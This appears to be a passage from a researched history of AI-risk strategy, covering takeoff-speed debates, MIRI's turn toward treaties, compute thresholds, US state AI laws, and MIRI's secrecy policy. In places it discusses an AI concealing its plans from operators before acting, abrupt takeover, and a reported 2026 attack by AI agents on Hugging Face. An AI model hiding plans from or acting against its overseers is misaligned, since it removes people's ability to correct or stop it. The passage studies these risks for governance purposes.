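Later systems partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. DeepMind's StarCraft II program needed human games to get started, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists 18 people for its data section, more than for its architecture. This favours Hanson's view that content matters. But Hanson had also expected AI to need many specialised parts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3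 as of AlphaGo Zero, because one simple design with a lot of compute beat many specialised programs at their own tasks.

### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, published an influential essay against a sudden takeoff. He made the testable prediction that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At 3% annual growth, the economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. If Christiano is right, there will be several years of growth unlike anything in modern history before the first year in which the economy doubles.

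His main argument is that developers would have an incentive to build weaker but profitable systems first. Suppose someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the economy, because its owner would earn six months of huge profits. The most powerful system would therefore arrive when slightly weaker ones already existed, so its builders would have less of an advantage. Similarly, AIs that are mediocre at self-improvement would come before AIs that are great at it.

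Christiano also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or run an economy, so that ability could appear abruptly as a by-product of other changes, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along.

A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very fast. Christiano later sketched a path in which AI doubles the speed of research in a year, doubles it again in six months, and then again in three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. He expected something close to Good's intelligence explosion, but thought whole industries would be part of it.

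According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a sudden takeoff gives little warning, while a gradual one leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments. But the outcome of a gradual takeoff depends on competition among many parties, and nobody is really in control.

### The exchange of September 2021

Yudkowsky wrote a response to the essay in September 2021, and then he and Christiano argued about it in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly weaker AI would come before any very powerful one, but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. He supported this with two examples. Fermi's nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions.

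Yudkowsky also rejected the economic test. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little for growth if approval takes years, so he expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until an AI killed everyone. This makes the test nearly useless for settling the argument in advance. In 2026 the world economy was nowhere near doubling in four years, but Yudkowsky would expect that whether or not AI had become much more useful, and Christiano would expect it until AI had.

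Christiano's best reply was that AI would join a process already under way. Human researchers were already improving AI at a measurable pace, and he thought AI would contribute more than they did once it could do the work roughly as fast. From then on, he expected AI's usefulness to double in about a year, not in weeks. If one system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to Fermi's nuclear pile, where a tiny increase in the multiplication factor turns a reaction that dies out into one with runaway growth. The analogy supports him only if AI must sustain its improvement alone, and thousands of researchers were already sustaining it.

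Christiano said that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He didn't expect one in an industry that had already invested trillions.

Christiano also wanted to bet, and suggested Codex, OpenAI's new coding model. He guessed that it would quickly reach some income below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano objected that someone who predicts so little in advance can't later say that events proved him right. This objection is fair, and it applies to much of what Yudkowsky said about AlphaGo and GPT-3.

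Christiano's record since then is mixed. He expected coding assistants to improve step by step and speed up programming greatly before any takeoff, and they did. He also expected investment to grow towards trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. By 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions a year. But income from coding tools grew faster than Christiano guessed. He had it doubling every year from $10 million in 2021, which gives $160 million in 2025. That December, Anthropic said its Claude Code product was earning at an annual rate of $1 billion. Christiano also thought the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its large lead as Google caught up. Instead, Nvidia became the world's most valuable company, which shows that one firm can stay ahead for years even when everyone else in the market has a reason to catch up.

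Yudkowsky made a concession of his own that month. Deep learning, he said, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He called this a case of being wrong, but he meant that events had gone further in his direction than he had. That is reasonable as far as generality goes. It leaves out compute, where he had been wrong in the other direction. (He later attributed the field's reliance on huge computers to the cognitive limits of its researchers, an explanation that would survive almost any success achieved with huge computers.)

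### Did the small team count as a failed prediction?

In June 2022 Christiano returned to the subject in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He doubted that Yudkowsky understood how research fields make progress. He cited Yudkowsky "incorrectly predicting" that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, and expecting that real AI would probably come from "a small group rather than a large industry".

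Readers later disagreed about whether "incorrectly" applied to both the small-team scenario and the Higgs boson. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who still defends a version of the scenario, wrote that Christiano had called it a failed prediction. A reader objected that the word applied only to the Higgs boson. Byrnes changed his text to say that Christiano had offered the view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment. This is the better reading, because a forecast about who will build AGI can't fail until somebody has built it.

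Christiano wrote that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had at the time of the debate. He said people were now mostly discussing whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion, which he called a completely different game.

But in the same 2022 post he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world unrecognisably within years, possibly months. He also agreed that a catastrophe might look like an abrupt coup, and that there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger beforehand. He disagreed about the order of events, expecting AI to help substantially with research, including safety research, before it could improve itself at extreme speed.

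Yudkowsky thought the last warning might be useless or never come. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would have good reason to wait, and one that could hide all of them might follow two hours later. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits Christiano's expectation that weaker systems will misbehave visibly first, but it doesn't show that stronger systems will also misbehave visibly.

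AlphaGo is a small test of how much warning outsiders get. Yudkowsky remembered expert forecasters giving it a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, but a reader who checked found that the forecast on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was 65% the day before the first game. The forecasters had good information by then, because DeepMind had announced in January that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion the previous October. DeepMind therefore had about five months' notice that its program might beat the best players, while everyone else had six weeks.

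### Scoring the 2008 predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* was an attempt to settle who had done better so far. To avoid picking convenient examples, the scorer used only the collected debate and kept to predictions on which strong evidence had arrived in the following 15 years or so. The question each time was which man's view would have left a believer more surprised. Five predictions seemed fairly easy to call:

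| Yudkowsky's position | Who was closer | Main objection or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-entered store of knowledge, was not promising | Yudkowsky | Cyc still has customers |
| AI would come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky | Both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned | Hanson | Developers still train most new language models from scratch |
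| One project's improvements would rarely help another | Hanson | Yudkowsky may have meant what a trained AI learns about its own thinking |
| Algorithms would matter much more than compute | Hanson | Better methods also mattered, and finished models can run on small machines |

The scorer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, with a range from "about the same" to "much better". Of the three verdicts in Hanson's favour, the one on compute is the best supported. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996.

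Readers argued most about the third row. Hanson had predicted that AI designs would converge, as car designs did, and that this would make sharing easier. Most leading models are now transformers, and researchers have joined a trained image model to a trained language model with only a simple linear conversion between them. But averaging the weights of two language models generally works only if they shared the early part of their training. Learned skills are therefore harder to share than methods, so Hanson's win here is narrower than the table suggests.

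The scorer left two other questions open. One was whether human content matters less than the right architecture, on which the evidence from Go and from language models conflicts. The other was whether simple designs would generalise widely. Yudkowsky later said he had argued for something like this by pointing out that people design cars even though no part of the brain is for that, but the scorer searched the book and couldn't find the argument.

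In a shorter tally, one reader credited Yudkowsky on generality and early arrival, and Hanson on compute, capital and large projects. This seems about right. None of these points tests how fast an AI would advance once it could do AI research by itself, because no AI had reached that point when the scorer wrote.

### The gap between leaders in 2026

The claim that one project pulls ahead is easier to check, at least before a takeoff. In late 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind.

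No project was far ahead, even though AI already wrote most of the leading laboratories' code. This is good evidence against the idea that a project gets far ahead as soon as its AI becomes useful for building AI. It is weaker evidence about where the laboratories really stand relative to each other, because they hold back stronger models and choose when to release the others.

It also can't rule out a decisive lead later, because the gap in ability that a given delay produces depends on how fast AI is improving. If one laboratory is four months ahead and AI ability on some measure doubles every year, the leader is about 26% better than its rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 16 times better, and if it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times. These growth rates are invented, but they show how a modest lead could become overwhelming even if it stayed four months long.

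That happens only if the delay stays the same while research accelerates. If rivals also catch up faster, and the delay shrinks in step with the doubling time, the leader stays 26% ahead. Hanson would expect this, because discoveries leak and a rival's AI could copy them quickly. A leader that kept its methods secret would be harder to copy, and if its advantage came from having more chips, a rival would still have to wait for someone to make them.

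## 1999 to 2026: how the scenario led safety groups to neglect government, and what changed

Governments appear in the Singularity Institute's early plans mainly as an obstacle. In a plan published on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that the easiest and safest path to smarter-than-human AI would need, among other things, rich supporters in Silicon Valley, supercomputer vendors who would at least "turn a blind eye" to the final run, and "no interference from politicians". He thought this was probably too much to hope for, because people other than technology enthusiasts would eventually hear about the project.

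If governments did interfere, he planned to fight the regulations and evade them if that failed. He did not expect an enforceable ban on AI research in the United States, and thought limits on public funding or rules about disclosure were more likely. But he thought a few plausible laws could force the project to move to Australia or even China, so it should keep copies of its work in several other countries. He saw a slight chance that legislators would decide a ban was pointless if they could see that the project was ready to leave. Under a complete ban, the developers should be able to go underground, hiding their identities and submitting encrypted code.

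The plan didn't address whether regulation might make AI safer. Yudkowsky still thought delay was the main danger, so he saw any law that slowed the project as a threat. He lost confidence in that view in late 2002, but the institute didn't make government its priority for another twenty years.

### Everyone, a majority or a few

Yudkowsky gave a more careful reason for this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

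- A **unanimous** strategy fails if even a small group refuses. Getting the whole world to give up a technology, as Bill Joy had proposed, is usually of this kind.
- A **majoritarian** strategy needs most of a large group to act, such as a legislature or the world's governments. Slowing a technology down is an example.
- A **local** strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place, for example to speed up a desirable technology.

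He considered unanimous strategies impossible, and thought majoritarian ones sometimes worked, given decades and some luck. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising $100 million is hard but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

With AI, the choice depended on how much harm a single project could do. If one hostile AI could not cause a global catastrophe, it would be enough for most developers to be careful. Yudkowsky suggested that laws could then require researchers to report publicly how they would keep their AIs Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. But such laws would not be enough if there were what he called a first-mover effect, where the first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence determined the outcome, because one careless developer could then cause a catastrophe. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were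 likely, so he planned for a world in which the first AI had to be Friendly. Making it Friendly would be extremely difficult technically, but only one project would have to succeed.

If no sharp jump came, he thought it should be possible to switch to a majoritarian strategy, and the technical work would still be useful. A group that planned for slow growth and then met a first mover would have no second chance. That risk is a good reason to do the technical work, but a poor reason to do only that. He said himself that political movements take decades, so a group that waited to see how AI developed might start one too late. He also wrote that humans can't decide whether a single defector could cause a catastrophe, any more than they can decide the speed of light. This is only partly true, because the harm one AI can do depends on who else has AIs and chips, and governments can influence who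 has them.

The other claims in the small-team scenario made regulation look unenforceable as well as insufficient. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight. They also thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give over competitors. If AI was mainly a software problem, inspectors could check every data centre and still miss a project run on computers in an office or home.

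### Early work on arms control

A few people at or close to the institute did study governments. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined the claim that competition between countries must defeat any attempt to regulate AI. Its proponents sometimes pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Shulman discussed how AI differed from nuclear weapons.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison in an outline for a longer paper. They found three main differences:

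- **The value of a lead.** The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could put a country many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely.
- **Accidents.** Developing AI could cause a catastrophe even if nobody used it as a weapon. Everyone would bear that risk, but the winner would get most of the benefit.
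- **Verification.** Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines across whole countries, and a country that cheated might soon be too powerful to punish.

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI treaty would be harder to agree on and enforce. They accepted that AI might need little hardware and might advance explosively, but still thought governments mattered. The scenario was therefore a reason to expect a treaty to be difficult, but not a sufficient reason to ignore the subject.

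### A race between two teams

The best-known result of this early work is a mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety competing teams would give up in order to build the first AI. Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow at MIRI, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published it. Each team in the model has three quantities:

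- *c* is its capability, which it draws at random from between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is its enmity towards the other teams, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

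Suppose two teams, with *µ* = 1, don't know their own or each other's capability, and both have chosen safety *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 1/(2*e*). If enmity is 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity is 0.5, they choose complete safety.

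Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, that level is only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

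Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might draw gives these risks:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know about each other's capabilities than when they know nothing about anyone's, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to do the same to stay ahead. Adding teams also raises the risk. When teams know nothing about capabilities and consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), the risk of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

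Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Governments can help with these, and none of them requires small teams. But the model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome. It also assumes that every team has the same attitude to safety, so it can't show whether an unusually careful newcomer would help. Adding an ordinary third team raises the risk in the model from 50% to 67% when teams have no knowledge of capabilities and enmity is 1.

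### Something to count

In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. It set out questions about the technology and its inputs, the politics of companies and states, and what good governance of AI would look like. Dafoe offered few answers, but the agenda gave researchers who worried about AGI a list of questions about government to work on.

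Growing training runs had meanwhile made it possible to enforce rules on AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute is a good target for regulation:

- Large runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them.
- Chips are physical objects, so governments can keep them from particular users. This is much harder with data, algorithms or finished models.
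- Computing power is easy to measure and report.
- A small number of companies dominate several key steps in making the chips.

A rough calculation shows that a leading training run would be hard to hide. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a leading AI chip in 2023. A run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days then needs about 29,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they use about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. This requires a large data centre, and few organisations could pay for such a run.

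Lawmakers have therefore used the number of operations to decide which models to regulate. The threshold is 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's law. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends such thresholds mainly as a first filter, because better data and algorithms can make a model more capable without more compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in 28 months. DeepSeek-V3 stayed below both thresholds while nearly matching its best American rivals.

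A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Regulators can raise a threshold to keep the number manageable. But thresholds work only if the most dangerous models are among the largest, so they would fail if a discovery made it possible to build AGI with little compute.

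### MIRI asks for a treaty

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) explained that the difficulties of an international agreement had seemed so obvious that MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution. MIRI had since lost most of that hope, and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected.

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a US Senate forum that year, which Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking the participants how likely they thought a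 doomsday scenario was.

OpenAI's GPT-4 also affected the decision, because it made some people at MIRI think that someone might build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic advances. If they were right, a ban on large training runs could work. Such a ban would do little to stop an AGI that came from a new insight, as MIRI had expected in 2010.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that public communication and policy were now the top priority. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. A treaty to do this would block the January 2000 plan's ways around a ban, which had relied on moving to a country without one. If governments would not agree to stop, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt a dangerous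 project or the whole field later.

MIRI considered these efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. One staff member disagreed with the new priorities. They argued that MIRI was better at research and should direct more of it at safety standards, including how to regulate AI using scientifically sound measurements. That research would have been useful, because regulators can't enforce a safety standard if nobody knows how to measure whether an AI meets it.

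### The first state laws

The laws that American states have passed so far are much milder than the ban MIRI wants. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and appointed a working group to propose an alternative. The bill that followed, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the California Legislature's official analysis. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes it as covering general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

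California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and release reports on their models, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control" among the dangers that concerned the legislature. The California State Assembly recorded AI safety groups and Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and two technology industry groups as opponents.

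New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that the act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

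Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026). The law is based on those of California and New York but adds yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says the audits begin in 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the auditors to financial accounting firms. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as part of a push by the states to create a national framework in the absence of federal rules.

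These laws resemble what Yudkowsky suggested in 2006 for a world without a first-mover effect, which was to make developers report how they kept their AIs safe. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. That is sensible if dangerous systems arrive gradually and regulators have time to act on what they learn. If Yudkowsky is right about sharp jumps, a company could comply with all three laws and still build the AI he fears. The laws also wouldn't reach a small, secret project, though the law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 addresses possible future risks from smaller systems and requires a yearly review of its definitions.

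### Why it took so long

MIRI's own account of its history supports the charge that it neglected government. It lists its main efforts before 2023 as speeding up AI, then working on alignment, building communities concerned with existential risk, and two further programmes of alignment research, but not policy. Shulman and others did work on policy, but it was never the main effort.

The small-team scenario explains much of the delay. It gave the institute a coherent reason to think that a law would fail, and Muehlhauser was still using that reason in 2012. But it doesn't explain the whole delay, because OpenAI published its figures on the growth of training runs in 2018, five years before MIRI changed course. When MIRI did change, it cited the public's response and its own despair about technical work, and didn't mention that chips had become easier to count. Larger training runs made a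 moratorium more practical, but the public's reaction seems to have done more to persuade MIRI to ask for one.

The founders' politics may also have played a part. Yudkowsky announced the plan in a January 2000 email whose signature included the phrase "Voting for Libertarians", and his readiness to evade regulation fits that. This is thin evidence, however. He had a separate reason to oppose delay at the time, and in 2023 he called for a treaty that would give governments enormous power over computing. Politics probably affected the tone of the 2000 plan more than the institute's later decisions.

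Perhaps nobody in government would have listened. Joy's famous warning in 2000 led to no ban, and before ChatGPT few politicians had seen an AI system that made the danger seem real. But MIRI had hardly tested whether officials would listen, because it had mostly talked to technical audiences. Its surprise at the reaction in 2023 suggests that it had been too pessimistic, at least about what people would say once they had used a chatbot.

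The early institute has a good defence for neglecting government. Its tiny budget would not have persuaded a legislature, and there was no regulatory threshold to propose and no large AGI company to regulate. Hardly anyone else was working on the theory of Friendliness. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues said they were too small to do all the research themselves and wanted to concentrate on work whose benefits would grow over time.

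The theory did not produce what the institute had hoped for. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". This doesn't show that the original choice was wrong, because nobody could have known it in 2004. A better objection is that the institute need not have given up any theory to do more work on governments. Shulman's papers took part of one person's time, and in 2011 the institute was also paying for books on rationality. The neglect was reasonable in the institute's first decade, but much less so after 2018, when the growth of compute was public and Dafoe had published a list of questions that needed researchers.

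## 2000 to 2026: secrecy as policy

Yudkowsky gave up open-source development in September 2000 because he thought a small private team could build the seed AI. The small-team scenario also gives a stronger reason for secrecy, because if AGI is one good idea away, anyone who publishes that idea makes it available to careless programmers.

This argument depends mainly on the scenario's first three claims: that the missing piece is an insight, that a few people can use it, and that they need only modest hardware. A paper can give away an insight, but if AGI takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, that helps only the few organisations that own them. The next two claims, that the rise is fast and that one project pulls ahead, imply that publishing the insight would be a mistake no one could correct. The sixth claim, that outsiders get little warning, is partly a result of secrecy, because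 outsiders see less when more projects hide their work.

The institute was cautious about publishing long before it had a formal policy. In 2011 it told Karnofsky that releasing anything useful for building AGI could work against its mission. Its researchers later developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that they "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it had no practical engineering use.

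### MIRI's second private effort

In its fundraising appeal of December 2017, MIRI (2017) described the most likely way for humanity to survive AGI:

1. Researchers steer the field towards kinds of AI that people can understand.
2. A careful project with a lead over its rivals builds an AGI that has only the abilities it needs for a few science and engineering tasks.
3. The project uses this AGI to develop a technology that ends the immediate danger from AI.
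4. Humanity takes its time over decisions about the long-term future.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, later said his best concrete idea for the third step was a limited AGI that could safely design nanotechnology capable of, for instance, uploading a human mind to a computer. He didn't have much confidence in it, and thought every AGI team should have a specific plan of its own.

The project in the second step would need "research closure", meaning that its results would stay inside the project. It would also need leaders who understood the danger, and non-technical managers who would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code. MIRI thought no existing project met all these conditions. It no longer assumed that a small team would build AGI, and said the builders might be anything from a start-up to a multinational collaboration.

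Some readers mistook the list for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that MIRI was working on the first step and was "not trying to develop AGI". The list still described a version of the build-it-first plan, but an unnamed project would build the AGI.

MIRI's new research was ambitious even if it never led to an AGI. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI, one that people could understand from the start. The work involved writing experimental software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, so MIRI now had work for good engineers as well as for an unusual kind of mathematician.

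It set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. The first engineers included a former Google employee and the former lead architect of a search start-up. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, joined in 2018. By December 2019 the research team had grown by eight, and a ninth recruit, due in February, would bring it to 20.

Spending rose even faster:

| Year | MIRI's total spending |
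|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.73 million |
| 2017 | about $2 million |
| 2018 | just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | about $6 million |
| 2020 | slightly over $7.4 million |

MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020. In 2017, Sutskever wanted OpenAI to spend roughly that much on GPUs in a single year. MIRI's total covers the whole institute, including its older mathematical research, and the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

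### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most of MIRI's research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares's main worry was that nobody could predict where a basic insight would lead. He thought a discovery like interval arithmetic would be safe to publish. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations safer but no faster. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do this itself. If MIRI's work turned out to be like probability theory, publishing it might help people build dangerous AI years later.

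Soares also thought secrecy would speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided thinking about whole areas when they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that the outsiders learned much from it. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose discoveries about electricity and magnetism became far more useful once James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

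This reasoning reflects the small-team scenario. Soares thought history showed that such conceptual advances regularly come from small communities, and he feared that one of them might open a new route to AGI. He admitted that the danger mattered less if deep learning was already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone. But people at MIRI disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

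The case for caution was weaker than it looks. MIRI was not trying to match existing methods on speed or efficiency, and the leading models of 2026 came from deep learning with enormous amounts of compute. A new foundation that was easier to understand but slower would probably have been little help to a careless developer. But nobody could be sure of that in 2018. The argument that researchers think better in private also doesn't depend on how useful the work would have been to such a developer.

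### What the secrecy cost

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess recruits, raise money and get feedback, and outside researchers would not be able to build on its work. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

Recruitment suffered less than he had feared, since MIRI came close to its target. The effect on fundraising was mixed. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported that several donors either disagreed with the policy or felt they lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. It is hard to tell from outside whether a secret programme is going well.

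MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, kept giving. The foundation, which supports AI safety work, had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations and trouble judging the technical quality of its research. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, and in 2020 it recommended a further $7.7 million, an amount based on a committee's combined judgments. By December 2020, about two-thirds of the support MIRI had listed for that year came from Open Philanthropy. MIRI was not short of money despite its secrecy, but the secrecy made it hard for other potential donors to judge MIRI by its public work.

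MIRI also lost a way of checking its forecasts. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant had predicted how much progress its published research would make in five areas during 2018. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) rated the results below his predictions in three areas and equal to them in two. More of the research had stayed private than he expected, so the ratings were a poor measure of MIRI's overall progress. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would disclose.

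Kmett wrote that part of what he wanted to do didn't seem to work in private, because he needed much more outside feedback. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* said there was merit in a central organisation that was open internally but closed to outsiders, because its researchers could share dangerous ideas with each other. But it argued that MIRI had not lived up to its potential as one.

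MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the programme had largely failed. In it, Soares said he didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI stopped the programme partly because progress had been too slow. Some of the staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the work, and the rest moved to new experiments.

MIRI adopted the policy partly for speed, so the slow progress is awkward, though the research might have gone even more slowly in public. The lack of technical details in the announcement was a clearer loss, because other researchers could not help find out which of the three explanations was right, and someone who later had the same idea might spend years repeating the failure.

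### Which kinds of openness are dangerous

MIRI had asked whether one kind of research was safe to publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, considered openness more broadly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because a developer can be open about some of these and not others.

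He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short run. An idea takes almost no effort to share once it exists, so openness lets more people use it. Openness can weaken the incentive to invent, but companies have other reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers who want their work read.

The long-run effects were harder to judge. Openness would probably bring advanced AI sooner. That might help people alive today, who could otherwise die before they saw the benefits. But someone who cares mainly about future generations should care more about whether AI arrives safely than when. Openness might also make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits for itself.

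Bostrom's main concern about openness was its effect on a race to build AGI. To use invented numbers, suppose the leading project is a year ahead, half of its lead comes from methods that only it knows, and making its AI safe would take eight months. It can do the safety work and still finish first if it keeps its methods secret, but publishing them would cut its lead to six months and force it to choose between safety and winning. Openness about safety techniques and goals doesn't have this drawback, and Bostrom thought both were plausibly good in the short and the long run.

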